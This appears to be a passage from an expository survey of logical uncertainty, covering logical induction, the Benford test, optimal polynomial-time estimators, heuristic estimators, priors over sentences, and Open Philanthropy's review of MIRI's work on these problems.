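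*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It treats a model's probabilities for a finite set of statements with known logical relations as prices. Its measure of incoherence is the largest profit someone can guarantee by trading at most one share in total. If a model gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.6, selling half a share of each brings in 60 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever is true, so the measure is at least 0.1. The prices must also stay the same when the question is rephrased or asked in another language. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this test applies to a model at a single moment, but someone must supply the logical relations.

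The prices also depend on the order of the traders on the list. The hundredth trader's $1 version has a weight of 2^(−101), so even if every success doubled its money, it would need about a hundred successes before it had a dollar to bet. This dependence doesn't undermine the long-run theorems, because the properties above hold for every order, much as the guarantees of Solomonoff induction hold for every choice of programming language. But the criterion doesn't determine a limiting price for an independent sentence such as "PA is consistent", so we can't use it to decide how strongly to believe that sentence.

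Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that there is no obvious way to direct the algorithm towards a single question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. They speculate that another algorithm could choose what to work on, and use a partly trained logical inductor to predict which other facts are likely to be relevant.

### Acting on the prices

An agent that uses a logical inductor to make decisions also has trouble conditioning on actions it won't take. Suppose every day it can take $5 or a closed box, and a long calculation determines what is in the box. The box always holds $10, and the price of "the box holds $10" has reached 99 cents. But the price of "the agent takes the box" is 1 cent, and the price of "the agent takes the box and it holds $10" is 0.1 cents. These prices are coherent. If the agent conditions on taking the box, it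 finds only a 10 per cent chance of getting $10, so it takes the $5.

Shares in both sentences about taking the box then become worthless. A trader that bought the second one because it was underpriced would lose money, so it couldn't correct the mistake. If this continues, the criterion forces both prices towards zero but doesn't guarantee a sensible ratio between them. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasoning about such impossible cases as an open problem. They expect a logical inductor to handle these cases reasonably until the deductive process rules them out, but they have not proved this.

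Oesterheld (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, builds the decisions into the standard. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. A hypothesis that recommends the box and promises $10 would therefore be tested and would keep its promise. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes this agent as giving each decision to the highest-bidding trader. It also describes both theories as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the economic idea that prices already reflect the available information. Oesterheld also proves a theorem about which strategies such agents can converge to when they play against one another.

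## Which algorithm for logical uncertainty should an idealised agent use?

A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence, but its estimates about actions it never takes may be wrong. Oesterheld's agents test their options, but they learn about rewards rather than assessing every sentence of arithmetic. No known algorithm meets all the requirements researchers have proposed for a logically uncertain agent, and some of those requirements contradict one another. Choosing an algorithm therefore means deciding which requirements the agent can do without.

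### What researchers have asked for

In *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* (MIRI, 2015), Soares and Fallenstein describe a box with one chute where a ball enters and two where it might come out. Someone may understand the machine inside completely and still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come out of. One of the two outcomes is logically impossible, but this person doesn't know which and has to reason about both. Soares and Fallenstein ask what such an impossible possibility is, and what prior probability each possibility should have. They wrote in the abstract that no satisfactory theory yet existed.

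A year later, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements from the literature, some of them decades old. Most of them come under six headings:

- Coherence in the limit: the agent's beliefs should converge to coherent probabilities.
- Good beliefs before proof: a program can't output both 0 and 1 on the same input, so the probabilities of these outputs should add up to at most 1 even before the run ends. An agent that is coherent only in the limit could give both a probability of 1 until then. The agent should also use statistics where it has nothing better, as people do with late digits of pi.
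- Computability: a program should be able to produce the beliefs and improve them, preferably fast enough to be useful.
- Non-zero probability for independent sentences: the agent should never be stuck at probability 0 or 1 on a sentence without a proof or refutation.
- Self-knowledge: the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962 that anyone who knows something should know that they know it. Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, because it is unclear where the series should stop. They also ask that an agent expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.
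- Use in decisions: in 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage asked for a theory that takes the cost of thinking into account. An agent should work on the claims that matter to its decision. It should also reason sensibly about false assumptions. Asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, mathematicians reply that some elliptic curves would not be modular. They don't reply that everything would follow.

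The list also includes Gaifman's condition, which no computable method with coherent limiting beliefs can satisfy. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their criterion to meet only two of the seventeen items on the list, computability and resistance to efficient traders, and proved that ten others follow. A logical inductor fails Gaifman's condition, runs far too slowly, and doesn't direct its computation towards particular questions. Garrabrant and colleagues consider two cases unclear. These are reasoning from impossible assumptions and the problem of old evidence, a problem the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980.

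### When someone else chooses the proofs

An agent's beliefs can also depend too much on which proofs it happens to see. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to the axiom of choice, an axiom of set theory that was once controversial. It then learns that the axiom implies a strange result, to which it had independently given probability 1/2. Conditioning rules out the case in which the axiom is true and the result false, so the axiom's probability falls to 1/3. A second such result lowers it to 1/5, and ten lower it to 1/1,025. People may react similarly to the Banach–Tarski paradox, a proof from the axiom that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size.

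Learning that other sentences imply the axiom raises its probability. If the agent had treated those sentences as independent, each with probability 1/2, ten such proofs would bring the axiom's probability back to 1/2. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* uses this effect to show that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push a sentence's probability as far up or down as they like without proving anything false.

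*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a remedy by Sam Eisenstat. It uses a version of Demski's prior that draws sentences at random and discards only those that contradict earlier ones by propositional logic, the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this without an oracle. When the agent sees a proof, it treats the proved sentence as the next one drawn, instead of just conditioning on the sentence being true. If every draw has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing φ, the probability of φ can't fall below that unless the sentences seen so far refute it. The same reasoning for ¬φ gives an upper limit. The agent's beliefs also converge to a coherent distribution.

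A logical inductor is safe from endless swings too, since its prices converge for any order of theorems that a program can generate.

### A prior that can confirm universal laws

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* starts from a different goal, that an agent should be able to become nearly certain that all ravens are black after seeing many black ravens. The paper uses higher-order logic, in which statements can be about functions and properties as well as objects.

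The prior considers only separating models. In these models, any two different functions give different results for some input that the language can name, so a law cannot fail only for objects without names. One simple way to build such a prior is as follows:

1. List the sentences that are true in at least one separating model.
2. For each sentence on the list, choose a separating model in which it is true.
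3. Give these models the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true.

This prior satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives positive probability to every sentence that is true in some separating model. The main theorem is that an agent can confirm every universal law that has a separating model if and only if its prior has both properties.

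For example, suppose a law has a prior probability of 0.01, and the probability that its first n instances all hold falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0.02 and on towards 0.01 as n grows. The law implies all its instances, so its probability given those instances is 0.01 divided by these numbers, which rises from 2 per cent to 10 per cent to 50 per cent and approaches 100 per cent. If the probability of the instances levelled off at 0.04, violating Gaifman's condition, the agent could never become more than 25 per cent confident of the law. If the law's prior probability were 0, it would stay at 0 however many instances the agent verified.

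An agent may also start with some known probabilities, such as a 1/2 chance that a coin lands heads. It can then adopt the distribution that fits them and otherwise differs least from the prior, as measured by relative entropy.

This prior is of little use for arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues proved that Gaifman's condition makes an agent that accepts PA certain of every arithmetical truth. The prior therefore describes an agent that learns empirical facts, such as facts about ravens, but already knows all the mathematics it will ever need.

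### The Benford test

In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues set limiting coherence aside and studied beliefs about statements that have not yet been proved. Their test uses a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast. The first is 3³ = 27. The second, written 3↑↑3, is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each one the exponent of the three below it. Garrabrant and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of this third number. The problem is to say how probable it is that the digit is a 1.

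All these numbers are powers of 3, and we can prove how often powers of 3 begin with 1. The base-10 logarithm of 3ᵏ is k times 0.4771..., and the first digit of 3ᵏ is 1 exactly when the fractional part of this logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, about 0.30103. As k increases, the fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 30.1 per cent of powers of 3 begin with 1. Six of the first twenty do. This is an example of Benford's law, by which low first digits are more common than high ones in many kinds of data.

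In the Benford test, a program has too little time to compute the numbers in a series. It passes if the probability it gives to "the n-th number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows. The test assumes that the numbers in this series follow Benford's law, and that no fast program can predict their first digits any better.

Anyone could pass by writing 0.30103 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. Take an infinite set of sentences that a fast program can recognise, each of which ZFC proves or refutes. The set is an irreducible pattern with probability p if no program can pick out a part of it with a clearly different frequency of provable sentences. More precisely, if a program of K bits picks out m of the sentences, the proportion that are provable must differ from p by less than

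cK√(log log m)/√m,

where c is a constant. With c = 1, natural logarithms and a 10-bit program, the proportion can be off by about 0.15 after 10,000 sentences, but only by 0.0017 after 100 million. Coin tosses with probability p would almost surely stay within such limits for some c.

To pass the general test, a program must give probabilities that approach p on every irreducible pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does this by looking for a good reference class. For each candidate probability P, it considers two kinds of short program. A program X selects a reference class that contains the sentence in question, and a program Y selects part of that class as a check. Let F be the proportion of provable sentences among the first Q settled ones that both programs select. The score is the larger of the length of X and

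|F − P|√Q / (K(Y)√(log log Q)),

where K(Y) is the length of Y. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X with the lowest score. It then outputs the P whose highest remaining score is lowest.

Suppose X has 10 bits, Y has 5, and 30.1 per cent of a million settled sentences are provable. A candidate probability of 0.5 scores about 25, while 0.301 scores 10, the length of X. With more settled sentences, the score for 0.5 grows without limit. The algorithm therefore favours simple reference classes unless a check finds a better way to divide them.

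The theorem describes only the limit. We know the first digits of only the first two numbers in the series, 2 and 7, so the observed frequency of 1s is still zero. The algorithm also isn't designed to obey the laws of probability in the limit. It estimates the probabilities of a sentence and its negation separately, and outside irreducible patterns the two estimates need not add up to 1.

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* reports that researchers had one approach that respected logical relations and another that learned statistical patterns, but found it difficult to do both at once. According to Soares, attempts to combine the advantages of the two led to logical induction.

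### Estimators with the smallest average error

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy and Appel, 2016) approaches logical uncertainty through computational complexity. The agent receives questions drawn at random from a known distribution and has only polynomial time to estimate each answer. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a noticeably lower average squared error on large questions.

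For example, an estimator might be given the product of two large random primes and have to estimate the probability that both primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This happens about a quarter of the time, so always outputting 1/4 gives an average squared error of 3/16. The estimator can do better by dividing the product by 4. If the remainder is 3, the answer is no. If it is 1, the primes have the same remainder, and the probability is 1/2. These estimates reduce the average squared error to 1/8. They are optimal if no efficient method can find out more without factoring the product, even though the product alone determines every answer.

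An optimal estimator's errors are almost uncorrelated with anything an efficient program can compute. Let P be the estimate, f the true answer, and Q any efficiently computable quantity between −1 and 1. Let c be the average of (P − f)Q. Changing P to P − cQ lowers the average squared error by at least c², so if P's average squared error is within 0.0001 of the best possible, c can't be larger than 0.01. If an efficient program can recognise a sizeable group of questions, setting Q to 1 on that group and 0 elsewhere shows that the average error on the group is close to zero.

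Two optimal estimators for the same problem also nearly agree on average, because otherwise averaging their estimates would give a lower error than either. Kosoy and Appel prove that optimal estimators obey approximate versions of several laws of probability, including laws for conditional probabilities. An optimal estimator exists for every problem of this kind if it can use advice, a short string for each question size that may be uncomputable. It doesn't need advice if an efficient program can generate questions together with their answers. This is easy for the primes, since the program can choose the primes first and then multiply them.

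A commenter on *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* suggested applying such estimators to sentences. Let a be the estimated probability that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and b the estimate for ¬φ. The suggested probability of φ is a/(a + b), so estimates of 0.06 and 0.02 would give 0.75. The commenter expected this to approach 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences as k grows. If the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, any nonzero a or b is an error, so the ratio means little. Optimality also guarantees only average performance, so an optimal estimator can be badly wrong about one famous conjecture.

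### Estimates that arguments can revise

Number theorists often estimate something they can't prove by assuming that two facts are independent until they find a connection. Near 10¹⁰⁰, about 1 number in 230 is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1 number in 53,000. But if n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate to about 1 in 26,500. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it to about 1 in 35,000, because when n is not a multiple of 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time instead of a third of the time. Correcting for the remaining primes in the same way gives about 1 in 40,000.

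Christiano, Neyman and Xu, in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), look for an algorithm called a heuristic estimator, which would take a precisely defined quantity and a list of arguments and output an estimate. A new argument can raise or lower the estimate, whereas a new proof never overturns an old one. The estimator only has to work out what follows from the arguments, not find them. One requirement is that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms.

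This line of work has no main theorem comparable to those for the other candidates. Christiano, Neyman and Xu found no existing estimator with all the properties they wanted, and present finding one as an open problem. It is hard to design an estimator that accepts good arguments but not spurious ones. Even correct arguments can mislead if someone picks them selectively. In the twin prime example, an estimator given only the argument about odd numbers would output 1 in 26,500, which is in relative terms further from 1 in 40,000 than the original estimate.

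*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its current estimate of the estimate it will give after being given more arguments should equal its current estimate of the quantity itself. A logical inductor comes to have a similar property with respect to its later prices.

In 2025, Neyman proposed a conjecture about whether enough good arguments exist. It concerns reversible circuits that map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits. Of the 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, we would expect about 2ⁿ to give outputs that also end in n zeros. For n = 10 that is 1,024, so a circuit with no such inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence. The conjecture is that a fast program can check a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no such inputs, but would accept no explanation for 99 per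 cent of random circuits. If this is false, some striking mathematical facts have no explanation that a heuristic estimator could use.

### The candidates compared

The first table covers the models that need an oracle or describe only a limit. Demski's prior belongs with the random complete extensions.

| | Random complete extensions | Expressive-logic prior | Self-reflective distribution | Reflective oracle |
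|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence in the limit | Yes, every draw is a complete extension | Yes, it averages over models | Yes, it also comes from complete extensions | Yes, if each query takes account of earlier answers |
| Good beliefs before proof | No, early approximations can be arbitrary | No, it starts out knowing all of arithmetic | No, its conditions concern only the limit | No, one query settles any provable sentence |
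| Computability | Only in the limit | Not even in the limit | Only in the limit | Only in the limit, and only for some oracles |
| Non-zero probability for independent sentences | Yes, a coin toss can go either way | No, false ones get 0 | No, it gives 0 to the true statement that it is reflective | Not guaranteed, since free answers can be one-sided |
| Self-knowledge | None built in | None, as arithmetic can't define it | Accurate to within any margin | Yes, about machines that share the oracle |
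| Use in decisions | Yes, with the chicken rule | Poor, as options the agent won't take get 0 | Risky, as the agent may procrastinate forever | Yes, agents that share it play equilibria |

The second table covers methods meant for ordinary programs. The entries for heuristic estimators are mostly aims.

| | Benford algorithm | Logical inductor | Optimal estimators | Heuristic estimators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
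| Coherence in the limit | Not attempted | Yes, traders would exploit a lasting gap | Approximate, on average over questions | An aim that no known estimator fully meets |
| Good beliefs before proof | Yes, on irreducible patterns | Yes, on patterns an efficient trader can use | Yes, with the least average error | The main aim, starting from independence |
| Computability | Yes, but slow | Yes, but extremely slow | Fast, but may need advice | Meant to be fast, given the arguments |
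| Non-zero probability for independent sentences | Not covered, as patterns contain only settled sentences | Yes, in the limit | Not covered by the definition | Not covered, as the work is about estimating quantities |
| Self-knowledge | None | Yes, with shrinking errors | Not part of the definition | An aim, as errors should be unpredictable |
| Use in decisions | None | Unreliable for actions the agent won't take | Limited, as questions come from a fixed distribution | No decision rule yet |

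### Is logical induction the answer?

The case for logical induction is that a single criterion implies many good properties. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the standard argument for Bayesian probability, which derives many good properties from avoiding a sure loss. They claim only a partial solution, and Levine calls logical induction one answer to how confident to be in a statement before there is a proof. Of the methods an ordinary program can carry out, logical induction does best in the tables.

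Several objections to earlier algorithms in Open Philanthropy's *Consolidated public reviews* also apply to logical induction. One outside reviewer pointed out that someone who has to decide after a short time has no assurance that the current probability is near its limit, and doubted that the limit is a useful probability if the sentence is independent of PA. The reviewer also saw no obvious way to include prior beliefs. Logical induction does a little better on this last point, since we can put the traders we trust near the top of the list.

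That reviewer was more interested in how to help a decision maker with limited resources, a topic the reviewer also worked on. Oesterheld's theory also starts from decisions, and uses rewards to determine which hypotheses to trust. The disagreement is partly about which problem depends on the other. Another reviewer thought that a theory of counterfactuals, or what would happen if the agent acted differently, would help with logical uncertainty, but that a theory of logical uncertainty would not help with counterfactuals. Soares replied with the example of two copies of a program playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. To compare cooperating with defecting, each copy has to consider both "the function I am computing outputs cooperate" and its opposite, one of which is logically impossible. Soares therefore considered logical uncertainty a prerequisite for counterfactuals.

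Earlier examples support both sides. The agents that faced program B chose differently only because of their logical probabilities, as Soares would expect. But the logical inductor that refused the $10 box had coherent prices and still had no reliable way to value the box. Better prices for ordinary sentences would not have helped, so some of the standards for logical probabilities may have to come from decisions.

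### Should the limit come first?

Soares defends studying ideal reasoning before practical methods, and suggests asking how one would design a system with a computer the size of Jupiter. A co-author of *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* likewise preferred to look for desirable limits with their approximations in mind, and described the requirements on a prior as a litmus test for ideas. A commenter objected that a prior can have properties its approximations lack, so the tests should apply to the whole process of assigning probabilities. The co-author agreed that the whole process should be tested, but still expected researchers to develop the prior and its approximation together.

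The history of logical induction gives the commenter's view some support. Garrabrant and colleagues set a standard for the whole sequence of prices, and coherence in the limit followed from it. They did not first choose a limiting distribution and then look for ways to approach it. The oracle models are still useful for showing which limits are possible, and they are the clearest way to study equally powerful agents.

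Mercier and colleagues, who see no use for limit-computable probabilities, suggest letting an agent consider inconsistent sets of sentences. The agent would have to be certain of B only once it had learned both A and that A implies B, so it wouldn't need to know every theorem. They haven't worked out such a theory, and Garber's small languages show how much they would still have to specify.

### Does any of this matter for real reasoners?

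Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI for work on the risks of advanced AI, so it had reviewers examine five MIRI results from 2015 and 2016, four of them on logical uncertainty. Its technical advisers generally did not think solving the problems MIRI was studying was crucial for reducing those risks. They thought the work especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. Kosoy's 2015 draft on optimal estimators received very mixed reviews. Despite strong reservations, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a sixth of the $3 million over two years that it had considered.

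One adviser would have preferred more research on existing systems, such as the work on double Q-learning. Q-learning, a common method for training programs by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is, and double Q-learning corrects this. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but expected the machine learning community to do it anyway. He thought their main disagreement was about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without understanding its reasoning in principle.

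The review is better evidence about how useful this research is for AI safety than about the right ideal for a reasoner. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the research's potential tentative. Only two people reviewed logical induction, after a presentation, because it was the newest of the five results and MIRI had not yet written it up. Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million for MIRI over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Christiano, the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work in 2016, went on to develop heuristic estimators, partly to understand trained neural networks.
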